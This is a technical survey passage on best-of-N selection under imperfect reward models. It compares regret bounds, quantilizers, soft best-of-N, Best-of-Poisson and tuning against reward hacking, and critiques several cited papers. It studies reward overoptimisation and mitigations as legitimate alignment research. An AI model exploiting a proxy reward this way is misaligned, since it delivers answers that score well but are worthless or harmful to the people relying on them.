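In the worked example, the bound is 0.016 + 1/N, compared with 0.13 for best-of-110. Part of the difference comes from dropping constants. With the constants included, the bound is 0.032 + 1/(N+1), which is much closer to the 0.047 for best-of-31 without ties.

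The 1/N term is correct only when there are no ties. The proof breaks ties with random numbers but doesn't account for selection favouring answers with high numbers. Suppose that exactly one answer in 16 passes a test, the scores are correct, and M = 16. With N = 1,600, the rule keeps 100 answers, but the number that pass is 100 give or take about 10. When fewer than 100 pass, some of the kept answers fail, so overall the rule returns a failing answer in about 3.9% of runs. Its regret against a comparator that always passes is 0.019, about 30 times 1/N. With ties, the error shrinks as √(M/N), the rate that the paper proves separately for other opponents.

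The guarantee is scaling-monotone, but the win rate itself can fall slightly as N grows. With perfect scores and M = 16, it drops from 94.1% at N = 16 to 91.7% at N = 17, because the rule starts picking from the top two answers instead of returning the best. Choosing N as a multiple of M avoids this.

The proxy that overrates one answer in 1,000 illustrates both rules at ε_pw = 0.001. The strongest comparator with a ratio of at most 16 has a win rate of 96.9%.

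| N | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, random pick from the top 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| 110 | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 96.2% |

Best-of-N does well at a suitable N but collapses at a large one, while the top-fraction rule stays near 96%. The user must still choose M, and a very large M would cause the same collapse. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where monotonicity isn't required.

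The idea of picking at random from the top fraction is older. Jessica Taylor proposed it under the name "quantilizer" in a paper announced in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She worried that an agent that maximises an incomplete objective may cause serious harm, such as crashing the stock market while trying to make money on it. The rule limits such harm because it makes no answer more than M times as likely. Without any assumption about the proxy, the selected answer therefore causes, on average, at most M times as much harm as a random reference answer.

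### The comparison with chi-squared regularisation

Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared method from the previous section, can have a win-rate regret many times that of the top-fraction rule, even with the best β. An example of their type has three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9375 | 0.5 | 0 |
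| Good | 0.0620 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |

The pairwise error is 0.001. The top-fraction rule with M = 16 gives good and bad answers the same weight and returns a bad one 0.8% of the time. The chi-squared rule weights answers by how far their scores exceed a threshold, which gives the bad answers much more weight. Even at its best β, it returns a bad answer 7.5% of the time. Against a comparator that always returns a good answer, the regret is 0.008 for the top-fraction rule and 0.072 for the chi-squared rule.

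The sizes of the scores cause the gap, not the chi-squared penalty. Replacing each score with its proxy quantile, counting ties as half, gives good answers a score of 0.97 and bad answers a score of 1.00. The chi-squared rule can then return a bad answer only 0.85% of the time, and its regret also falls to 0.008.

The same substitution gives a general guarantee. The win rate of a policy is the average true quantile of its answers, so win-rate regret is expected-reward regret with quantiles as rewards. The proxy and true quantiles of an answer differ by at most the average disagreement on pairs that contain it. Their mean squared difference is therefore at most ε_pw, and the previous section's bound for the chi-squared policy becomes 2·√(C·ε_pw). The top-fraction rule's bound at the best M, written in terms of coverage, is of the same order, √(2C·ε_pw).

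The comparison also reverses if squared error is small and the goal is expected reward. The two earlier hard examples, one with rare good answers and one with an overrated answer, both had a coverage of 16 and ε_RM = 0.01. For every M, the top-fraction rule has an expected-reward regret of at least 0.057 in one of them, while the chi-squared policy's regret is at most 0.024 in both.

### Which objective is right?

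The two verdicts on best-of-N are compatible. Huang and colleagues assume a small squared error and bound expected reward, while Sriraman and Block assume a small pairwise error and bound win rate. Which result is relevant depends on whether the size of reward differences matters for the task.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a separate argument for win rate, proving that only win rates, or transformed versions of them, respect both people's preferences and how often a model produces each answer. But if the Bradley–Terry model holds, expected reward is one of these transformed versions, because it equals the average log-odds of winning, up to a constant. How often people prefer one answer to another carries information about the size of the difference. The win rate in Sriraman and Block's theorems discards that information, because it counts a pair as a full win for the better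 answer even where human judges would split 51 to 49.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies training pairs in which the preferred answer is the winner of best-of-N. When the rejected answer comes from an independent draw, the learned rewards keep the true ranking, but their values depend on N and on the model that generated the candidates. This also supports treating the order of learned rewards as more reliable than their values.

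*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) disagrees, arguing that alignment needs data on how strongly people prefer an answer. Since annotators often find it hard to quantify quality, it asks them how much they would be willing to pay. If such data are available, the objection that nobody ever observes the size of a reward is much weaker.

The case for expected reward is clearest when rare answers cause severe harm, because win rate counts a catastrophic answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Suppose the one overrated answer in 1,000 has a true reward of −1,000 instead of 0. Going from a single draw to best-of-31 then raises the win rate from 50% to 94% but lowers expected reward from −1 to about −29.

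Win rate also doesn't measure how much better a rare excellent answer is. Suppose the top 0.1% of answers are worth 1 and all others almost 0. The proxy ranks everything correctly, except that it places the next 0.1% above the top group. It misorders only two pairs in a million. At large N, the win-rate regret against a comparator that returns the top group is 0.001, but the expected-reward regret is almost 1. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee expected reward, but their proof uses unbounded rewards. This example shows that the problem remains when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

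### Other opponents

Public evaluations often compare a model with a fixed, stronger opponent instead of with itself. AlpacaEval, for example, has used GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend both upper bounds to any opponent that makes no answer more than L times as likely as the language model does. For best-of-N, the terms with ε_pw grow by a factor of L:

win-rate regret ≤ E_M + L·(M + N)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−N/M).

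In the worked example, an opponent with L = 10 raises the bound for best-of-110 from 0.13 to 1.26, more than the largest possible regret. Ignoring constants, the bound for the top-fraction rule becomes L·E_M + L·M·ε_pw + √(M/N). The last term is larger than before because a strong opponent's answers may all have scores close to the cut-off, where small changes in the cut-off matter most.

L is probably enormous for a strong opponent and long answers. If the opponent makes each token of a 500-token answer 10% more likely than the language model does, it makes the whole answer 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20, times as likely. The extension is therefore useful mainly for opponents very similar to the model that generates the candidates. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the factor L is necessary.

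### Experimental evidence

Sriraman and Block report no experiments but cite those of Huang and colleagues, in which well-tuned best-of-N was competitive with the chi-squared method. Those experiments used pass-or-fail rewards, for which win-rate regret is exactly half of expected-reward regret, so the results can't be used to distinguish the two objectives. Khalaf and colleagues used graded rewards, with the established reward model AlpacaRM as the true reward, but measured the average true reward rather than a win rate.

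The closest test of the top-fraction idea comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents moved around a grid where one tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward, earned high observed reward but low true reward. A quantilizing agent earned similar observed reward and much higher true reward, though its results varied much more between runs. The best cut-off changed with the number of goal tiles, so this agent also needed tuning. The experiment measured average reward in a toy environment and did not test how the top-fraction rule affects a language model's win rate.

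## What does soft selection gain?

Best-of-N returns the top scorer however narrow its lead. Soft best-of-N lets the size of the lead matter:

1. Draw N answers independently from the language model and score them.
2. Return one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/λ).

The temperature λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. A draw that scores 0.3 higher than another is 20 times as likely to be picked at λ = 0.1, but only 1.35 times as likely at λ = 1. As λ goes to zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. As λ goes to infinity, it picks each draw with equal probability, so its output follows the reference model for any N. Unlike best-of-N, the rule depends on the scale of the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

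*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* describes soft best-of-N as equivalent to best-of-N with deliberately noisy scores. The equivalent procedure adds λ·G to each score, where G is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and returns the answer with the highest total.

### The output distribution

Each of the N draws is answer y with probability π_ref(y), and its chance of being picked depends on the other N − 1 draws, Y₁ to Y_(N−1). Adding up over the N positions gives

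π_(N,λ)(y) = π_ref(y) · average of N·e^(r̂(y)/λ) / (e^(r̂(y)/λ) + Σ e^(r̂(Y_i)/λ)),

where the average is over the other draws. For large N, the denominator is close to N·Z, where Z is the average of e^(r̂/λ) over reference answers. The output distribution therefore tends to the tilted policy π_λ.

The noisy version shows why, because the upper tail of λ·G falls like e^(−x/λ), and true reward levels off as N grows under exponential errors of this kind. Conditioning on a very high total r̂ + λ·G reweights the answers by e^(r̂/λ), the same reweighting as in the tilted policy.

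The table applies this to answers A, B and C from the first section, with correct scores. The last column shows the highest expected reward any policy can reach at the same KL divergence.

| Rule | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward | Highest reward at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.42 | 0.239 | 0.318 |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Soft best-of-64, λ = 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
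| Tilted policy, λ = 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.321 | 0.321 |

Soft best-of-4 is almost on the frontier, but it gets less reward than best-of-4. When the scores are correct, this is true of any other rule that picks from the same four draws. With 64 draws, soft selection gets more reward than best-of-4 at a smaller KL divergence, but it needs 16 times as many draws.

### How close is it to the tilted policy?

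*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound on the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-N. Let w(y) = π_λ(y)/π_ref(y).

1. The average of 1/x is at least one over the average of x. Applying this to the denominator of the output distribution gives π_(N,λ)(y) ≥ π_λ(y)·N/(w(y) + N − 1).
2. The KL divergence is therefore at most the average of log((w + N − 1)/N) over the tilted policy's answers. An average logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so this is at most log(1 + (C_λ − 1)/N), where C_λ is the coverage of the tilted policy.
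3. C_λ − 1 is the variance of e^(r̂/λ) over reference answers, divided by its squared mean. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this quantity lies between 1 and c = e^(1/λ). With mean μ, its variance is then at most (c − μ)(μ − 1). Dividing by μ² and choosing the worst μ gives (c − 1)²/(4c), which equals sinh²(1/(2λ)).

Since log(1 + x) is at most x,

KL(π_λ ‖ π_(N,λ)) ≤ sinh²(1/(2λ))/N.

At N = 64, the bound is 0.02 nats for λ = 0.5 but 86 nats for λ = 0.1, so it is uninformative near ordinary best-of-N. The paper derives λ ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε) as a sufficient condition for a divergence of at most ε. For N = 64 and ε = 0.1, this condition is λ ≥ 0.31.

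The 86 nats come from a worst case in which almost all answers score 0 and one in 22,000 scores 1. The tilted policy returns this rare answer half the time, while 64 draws almost never contain it. Even in this case, the actual divergence is 2.2 nats. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C_λ is 5 at λ = 0.1, and the bound from step 2 is 0.06 nats. Step 2 is therefore much more informative than the final formula whenever one can estimate C_λ.

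The paper also claims that no better rate than 1/N is possible, which is wrong. Its example has two possible answers, with rewards 0 and 1. If both are equally likely, then for λ = 1 and N = 2 the paper's formula gives 0.107 nats, but the exact divergence is 0.030. The calculation drops a term of order 1/N that cancels the leading one. The separate proof of a lower bound on total variation also fails, because it treats 1/(1 − δ) as smaller than 1. For a finite set of answers, a careful expansion gives

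π_(N,λ)(y) ≈ π_λ(y)·(1 + (C_λ − w(y))/N).

The probabilities are off by an amount of order 1/N, and the KL divergence shrinks as 1/N². The upper bound remains correct, but soft best-of-N approaches its target faster than the paper states.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on reward. If w is at most M + 1, Step 1 implies that π_(N,λ)(y) ≥ π_λ(y)·N/(N + M) for every answer y. So when rewards are nonnegative, the expected reward of soft best-of-N is at least N/(N + M) times that of the tilted policy. In the example with A, B and C, the paper's choice of M gives a maximum shortfall of 14% at N = 64, while the actual shortfall is 5%.

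The inequality holds for each answer, so it also applies to true reward when we select answers using the proxy. With enough draws, soft best-of-N is therefore about as good as the policy tilted by the proxy and has the same flaws.

Long answers can require a great many draws. Suppose an answer consists of m independent tokens, the reward is a sum over tokens, and v is the value of C_λ − 1 for a single token. By independence, C_λ − 1 for the whole answer is (1 + v)^m − 1. The paper's theorem has v^m instead, which is far too small when v is below 1. If v = 0.02, the tilt is about 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over 500 tokens. The bound from step 2 then requires about 190,000 draws to come within 0.1 nats of the tilted policy.

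### How far does it move from the reference model?

The output distribution also limits how much soft best-of-N can raise any answer's probability. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, each of the other N − 1 draws has at least e^(−R_max/λ) times the weight of y. It follows that

π_(N,λ)(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ N/(1 + (N−1)·e^(−R_max/λ)).

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the KL divergence from the reference model by the logarithm of the right-hand side. The bound is 0.97 nats for N = 64, R_max = 1 and λ = 1. As N grows, it levels off at R_max/λ, while the KL divergence of best-of-N can keep rising.

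In the hard limit, the bound becomes log 64 = 4.16, although the KL divergence of best-of-64 is at most 3.17. The gap between the bound and the true value in this limit is always at least (N−1)/N, contrary to an appendix's claim that it vanishes.

The procedure with Gumbel noise closes most of this gap. If we treat each answer and its noise as a single draw, soft best-of-N is ordinary best-of-N on these pairs. The pairs never tie, so the KL divergence between the distribution of the selected pair and that of a single draw is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. Discarding the noise cannot increase this divergence, so the sharper bound applies at every temperature. For N = 64 it is 3.17 nats, which is the smaller of the two bounds whenever λ is below 0.28.

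Neither bound accounts for how the scores are distributed. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (October 2026) makes this criticism of a bound that depends only on the range of rewards. It proposes a bound that users can estimate from samples and that exceeds the tilted policy's KL divergence by at most log 2.

A bound of this type takes little work to derive. Let p_i be the probability with which the rule picks draw i from a given set of N draws. The KL divergence of these probabilities from a uniform pick is

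Σ p_i·log(N·p_i).

Picking uniformly among the N draws would return an ordinary sample from the reference model. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the reference is therefore at most the KL divergence of its selection probabilities from uniform, averaged over sets of draws. This bound depends only on the scores. For the test suite that 20% of programs pass, with λ = 0.1 and N = 64, it is 1.64 nats. The true KL divergence is 1.61 nats, and the bound from the reward range is 4.16 nats.

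### The regret bounds, term by term

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also bounds regret against a comparator that always returns one of the truly best answers. It measures the proxy's error by

ε²_λ = λ·log(average of exp((r* − r̂)²/λ)),

where the average is over reference answers. At high temperatures, this tilted error approaches the mean squared error. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the square of the largest error on any answer. Suppose the proxy is off by 1 on one answer in 10,000 and correct on all others. The root mean squared error is 0.01, while ε_λ is 0.013 at λ = 1, 0.054 at λ = 0.2, 0.34 at λ = 0.1 and 1 in the limit.

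Let C be the comparator's coverage, and let Ĉ be the coverage of a policy that always returns one of the answers with the highest possible proxy score. The regret of soft best-of-N is at most

ε_λ·(√C + √Ĉ) + 2R_max·√(½·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + λ·log C.

- The first term is the cost of proxy errors, both on the comparator's answers and on the proxy's favourites.
- The second is the cost of having only N draws. It comes from the KL bound of the previous subsection but one and shrinks as N grows.
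- The third is the cost of softening, because even a perfect tilted policy sometimes returns an inferior answer.

For ordinary best-of-N, the third term vanishes and ε_λ becomes the largest error on any answer. The paper concludes that soft selection has the smaller bound when the tilted error meets certain conditions. If the proxy is perfect, hard selection has the smaller bound.

The bound for hard selection does not grow with N, unlike the √N term in the guarantee of Huang and colleagues. This is possible because Ĉ is specific to one proxy. But for open-ended text, the highest-scoring possible answer may be so improbable, and Ĉ therefore so large, that the bound exceeds any possible regret.

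Soft selection's apparent advantage comes largely from an unnecessary step in the proof. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to obtain a first term containing the ordinary root mean squared error, then replaces that error with the larger tilted error. Without this replacement, the first two terms are the same for both rules, and the third term always makes the bound for soft selection larger.

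Comparing the published bounds can be very misleading. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and a pass-or-fail grader accepts all of these but also one answer in 10,000 that is wrong. The table shows the bounds for N = 64.

| | Hard selection | Soft selection, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error term, as published | 4.47 | 0.24 |
| Error term, with mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost of finite N | 0.35 | 0.35 |
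| Cost of softening | 0 | 0.32 |
| Total, as published | 4.82 | 0.91 |
| Total, with mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Actual regret | 0.0005 | 0.029 |

Soft selection's published regret bound is five times smaller than best-of-64's, but its actual regret is more than 50 times larger. The grader is so accurate that best-of-64 almost never returns a wrong answer, while in about 3% of runs soft selection returns an answer the grader rejected.

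Another theorem in the paper bounds the gain in true reward over the reference model by the sum of two terms, one that grows with the KL bound and one that grows with the proxy's error. The paper presents this as a trade-off and concludes that some intermediate λ is best. But the theorem, like Mroueh's similar one, gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that proxy errors reduce true reward or that soft selection prevents this. In the hard limit at N = 64, the first term alone is 1.44·R_max, which is more than any possible gain.

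### A guarantee that does not worsen with N

Soft selection has one provable advantage. However large N is, it makes no answer more than e^(R_max/λ) times as likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, overrated answers therefore add at most √(e^(R_max/λ)·ε²_RM) to the regret, compared with at most √(N·ε²_RM) for best-of-N.

The rest of the argument uses results already derived. The tilted policy's proxy reward is at most λ·log C below that of any comparator with coverage C, because it maximises proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence. Soft best-of-N falls short of the tilted policy by at most R_max·M/(M + N), with M at most e^(R_max/λ) − 1. Adding the usual cost of proxy errors on the comparator's answers gives

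regret ≤ √(C·ε²_RM) + λ·log C + √(e^(R_max/λ)·ε²_RM) + R_max·M/(M + N).

Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. Soft selection with a fixed λ is therefore scaling-monotone, and this bound needs neither the tilted error nor Ĉ.

The guarantee itself is weak. For C = 16, ε_RM = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the first three terms add up to 0.70 at the best λ (about 0.18), compared with 0.58 for best-of-N at its best N and 0.08 for the chi-squared policy. The exponential in the third term makes the bound large. λ must be small to limit the loss from softening, but the tilted policy can then greatly favour a rare answer that the proxy overrates.

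### An experiment with a strong and a weak scorer

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tested soft selection by having OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, answer prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. It selected among the answers using two reward models, the relatively accurate ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) and the weaker Beaver (7 billion). GPT-4o then rated the harmlessness of each selected answer from 0 to 2, and the paper treated this rating as the true reward.

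With the weak scorer, true reward fell at large N under hard selection, and soft selection reduced the decline. There was no comparable decline with the strong scorer. This pattern is expected, since a fixed temperature limits how strongly selection can favor high-scoring responses.

The experiment covers one small generator and one kind of prompt. The judge rated only harmlessness, so a refusal could score as highly as a careful, useful answer. The judge's instructions also defined the ratings as 0, 1 and 2 but called for "1, 2, or 3". The results show that some temperature helps when the scorer is poor, but the paper gives no procedure for finding it.

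### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two parameters, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one answer, and runs ordinary best-of-N with the result as N.

Its distribution has a simple form on the scale of proxy quantiles. The selected answer has a quantile of at most u if the guaranteed draw does, which has probability u, and all the additional draws do as well. For K additional draws, the second probability is u^K, and its average over the Poisson distribution is e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating the product u·e^(−μ(1−u)) gives the density

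(1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)).

A policy tilted by the proxy quantile u has a density proportional to e^(cu) for some constant c. The Best-of-Poisson density is the same kind of exponential multiplied by a slowly changing factor, so the two policies are very similar. Khalaf and colleagues report that, at equal average quantile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the tilted policy by at most 0.007 nats. At μ = 3 the excess is about 0.0007 nats.

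Ordinary best-of-N was already close to this optimum, with an excess of about 0.02 nats for N from 2 to 4. The more practical gain is that μ can vary continuously, unlike N, which must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson doesn't save computation. At μ = 3, it takes four draws on average and has a win rate of 77.2% under correct scores, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

The near-optimality result assumes that the reward is the quantile. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this loses little generality because any continuous score can be converted to a quantile, but the conversion changes the reward being maximised. Best-of-Poisson therefore shares the weakness of best-of-N when a few answers are much better than the rest, because only soft selection on the original scores uses the size of the differences.

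### Tuning the strength of selection

The same paper gives a procedure called HedgeTune for choosing N, λ or μ. It aims for the hacking threshold, where true reward peaks:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards.
2. Convert the proxy scores to quantiles.
3. Estimate how fast the expected true reward changes as selection becomes stronger.
4. Find the strength at which this rate is zero.

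For Best-of-Poisson, the rate is the average of g(u)·(u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over selected answers, where g(u) is the average true reward at proxy quantile u. For soft selection, consider a fixed set of N draws with quantiles U_i and selection probabilities p_i. As 1/λ increases, each p_i changes at the rate p_i·(U_i − Σ p_j·U_j), so probability moves from draws below the current average quantile to those above it. True reward therefore rises as long as higher quantiles go with higher true rewards among the draws that the rule is likely to pick. In formal terms, the rate is the covariance between quantile and true reward under the probabilities p_i, averaged over sets of draws. (Here, λ applies to quantiles and not to the original scores.)

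The labels in step 1 are the main obstacle. Users need to collect them only once, but detecting a rare fault takes many labels. With the earlier proxy that overrates one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers would miss the fault 37% of the time, and the procedure would then find no threshold. Labelling only high-scoring answers would be more efficient. Of 100,000 answers, the 100 with the highest proxy scores would almost all be worthless, although users would first have to generate and score all 100,000.

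A setting where the rate is zero may also not be the best one. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers with proxy quantiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and above 0.999, and 0 for all others. Expected true reward is 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 near N = 45, and reaches 0.99 at N = 5,000. The rate is zero at both the early peak and the low point, so a search for a zero rate could return either, although the best result is at a much larger N. Evaluating a range of settings on the labelled sample avoids this. The paper acknowledges that soft selection is not guaranteed to have a single threshold and that simple estimates of its distribution were numerically unstable.

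### What tuning achieved

In a synthetic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They made the proxy correct except at the top of the score range, where higher scores meant lower true reward. They then measured the probability that the selected summary exceeded a random one by at least 10% in true reward. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5% of summaries, soft selection with the best λ beat best-of-N on this measure by about 10% from around N = 50.

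This comparison holds N fixed. Best-of-N is a limiting case of soft selection, so soft selection with λ chosen by true reward cannot do worse than best-of-N on the tuning data. A user who can tune λ could usually tune N instead, so it is fairer to compare the best result under each method.

In the experiment with trained proxies, tuned soft selection reached about the same peak as best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and avoided the decline at larger N. The researchers trained each proxy with four random seeds, once with clean preference labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The main text shows a selection of the noisy runs.

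A toy example in the same paper allows an exact comparison. True reward is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), where u is the proxy quantile, and is scaled to have a maximum of 1. It rises until u is about 0.92 and then falls to zero. Best-of-N has an expected true reward of 0.68 at N = 12 and 0.32 at N = 80. Soft selection with a very large N and the best temperature reaches 0.67. This recovers nearly all of the loss from drawing too many answers, but is slightly worse than ordinary best-of-N with 12 draws.

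## Which assumptions hold, and how should N be chosen?

The guarantees for best-of-N use different measures of the proxy's error, and a reward model that looks accurate by one measure can look poor by another. Consider three imperfect scorers for a prompt on which the true reward of reference answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

- Scorer A is correct except on one answer in 10,000. These rare answers are worthless, but A gives them a score of 1.
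- Scorer B is off by 0.01 on every answer, upwards or downwards at random.
- Scorer C returns the square of the true reward.

A and B have the same mean squared error, 0.0001. With A, a worthless answer is among the draws, and therefore wins, in 0.7% of runs at N = 74 and in 56% at N = 8,192. B is harmless at any N. To prove this, let a be the largest error on any answer, y the answer that best-of-N returns, and y° the truly best of the same N draws. Then

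r*(y) ≥ r̂(y) − a ≥ r̂(y°) − a ≥ r*(y°) − 2a.

The middle step holds because y has the highest proxy score. With a = 0.01, best-of-N loses at most 0.02 compared with perfect selection from the same draws. This bound holds in every run, whether or not the draws are independent.

C has a mean squared error of 1/30, more than 300 times that of A and B. But squaring keeps the order of the answers, so C always selects the best of the N answers.

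The table applies three bounds to the scorers, omitting constants from the first. The comparator picks at random from the best sixteenth of answers, so C∞ = 16. The largest-error bound adds e^(−N/16) to 2a to account for drawing too few good answers. Paired values are for N = 74 and N = 8,192, and a dash means the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible regret.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
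|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise error | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Regret bound from squared error | 0.10, 0.91 | 0.10, 0.91 | –, – |
| Regret bound from largest error | –, – | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| Win-rate regret bound from pairwise error | 0.02, – | 0.90, – | 0.005, 0 |
| Actual loss against perfect selection | 0.007, 0.56 | at most 0.02 | 0 |

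The squared-error bound is the same for A and B, so at large N it allows for A's losses even when the scorer is B. Only the largest-error bound shows that B is safe. The pairwise bound is informative for A at moderate N and for C at any N. It is useless for B, because many pairs of answers are so close in quality that an error of 0.01 reverses them at almost no cost. (A single draw has a win-rate regret of only 0.47 here, so a bound of 0.90 says nothing.)

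The other two bounds also work for C after taking the square root of every score, which removes the error without changing the selection. But finding the right transformation for a real reward model requires true rewards.

A bound that covers both A and B follows from the same short proof. Suppose the error is at most a, except on a share δ of reference answers. If none of these exceptional answers is among the draws, the loss is at most 2a. The probability that at least one is among them is at most N·δ, so with rewards between 0 and 1,

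expected loss against perfect selection ≤ 2a + N·δ.

For A at N = 74, this bound gives 0.0074, almost exactly the actual loss. We can also check it by sampling, unlike a bound on the largest error. If 10,000 random answers contain no error above 0.01, then with 95% confidence δ is below 0.0003 and the loss at N = 100 is at most 0.05.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that any reward model that ranks all answers correctly, as scorer C does, is optimal for best-of-N. It also proves that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores matters. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* defines overoptimisation as any positive value of its tilted error, so C counts as overoptimised even though true reward under C never falls as N grows.

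### Are selected answers scored as accurately as ordinary ones?

The theorems use the scorer's error on answers drawn from the reference policy. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as it is under that policy, so the scorer's average squared error can be up to N times as large on the selected answers. Scorer A nearly reaches this limit at N = 74, where its average squared error is 0.0001 on reference answers and 0.0074 on selected ones.

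A small average error on reference answers is a natural assumption if developers train the reward model on answers from the same language model. Huang and colleagues suggest this, but their experiments pair published reward models with several language models, as many users would.

The most direct recent test comes from Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?* (a different Gui from the author of the win-rate results). They generated 256 answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline up to N = 256. When they were given only the answer, accuracy on MATH-500 with one of them, Tulu, peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256. Among the top 1% of answers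 by score, the share of correct ones went from 5.4 points above the average to 3.1 points below it.

The missing question alone didn't cause this failure. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual input layout, the peak was at N = 96 and the later drop was not significant. An error measured with one input format may not apply to another.

They also analysed public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for small N, but pools of 32 provide little evidence about large N. Even scorer A would lose only about 0.003 at N = 32.

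Bad answers can also get the highest scores when errors are normally distributed but vary more for bad answers than for good ones. In simulations of this case by Gui, Shao and colleagues, true reward had fallen by N = 512 in four of six settings, and in the worst it was well below that of a random answer. Rank accuracy was still 83% in one of those four settings.

### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-N results?

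Users often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that resembles best-of-4. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84%, but scored only 66% on following precise instructions. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling.

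A correlation across reward models helps in choosing between them, but it doesn't show how large N can safely be. The benchmark has roughly 7,500 answers, written by 20 models and some people. Even if all the answers came from one reference policy, there would be a 47% chance that none of them exposed scorer A's fault, and one that did would lower its benchmark score by only about 0.05 percentage points.

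Predicting best-of-N performance from a benchmark also seems to be harder when quality depends on the user's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three personalised benchmarks with their rankings in best-of-N. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of the other two. These values, and those for reinforcement learning in the same table, are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six reward models. With six, chance alone produces correlations of about ±0.45, so the results don't show whether the rankings are related.

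A correlation computed over many prompts can also be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels, but picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have.

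Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts have better answers overall than others, and a judge that scores those answers higher gets a high correlation even if it can't pick the best answer to a given prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up 26% of the variance of the judge's scores and 19% of the variance of the labels, so they contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47.

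Ties made selection worse. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 very easy pairs. Landesberg warns that the improvement is less consistent for best-of-4. The four answers in the main test came from several models and system prompts, so the numbers may differ for repeated draws from one model.

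### Estimating coverage

Coverage is easy to estimate when answers are either right or wrong. For a comparator that picks at random from the correct answers, coverage is 1/p, where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose 20 of 400 sampled answers are correct. The estimate of p is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%, so coverage is probably between 13 and 31. If all 400 are wrong, then with 95% confidence p is below about 0.75% and coverage is at least about 133.

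Coverage must be estimated separately for each prompt. If p is 50% on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half, the pooled share of correct answers is 25.5%, which would give a coverage of about 4, while the actual values are 2 and 100. If p were 25.5% on every prompt, 12 draws would include a correct answer 97% of the time, but on the hard prompts they do so only 11% of the time.

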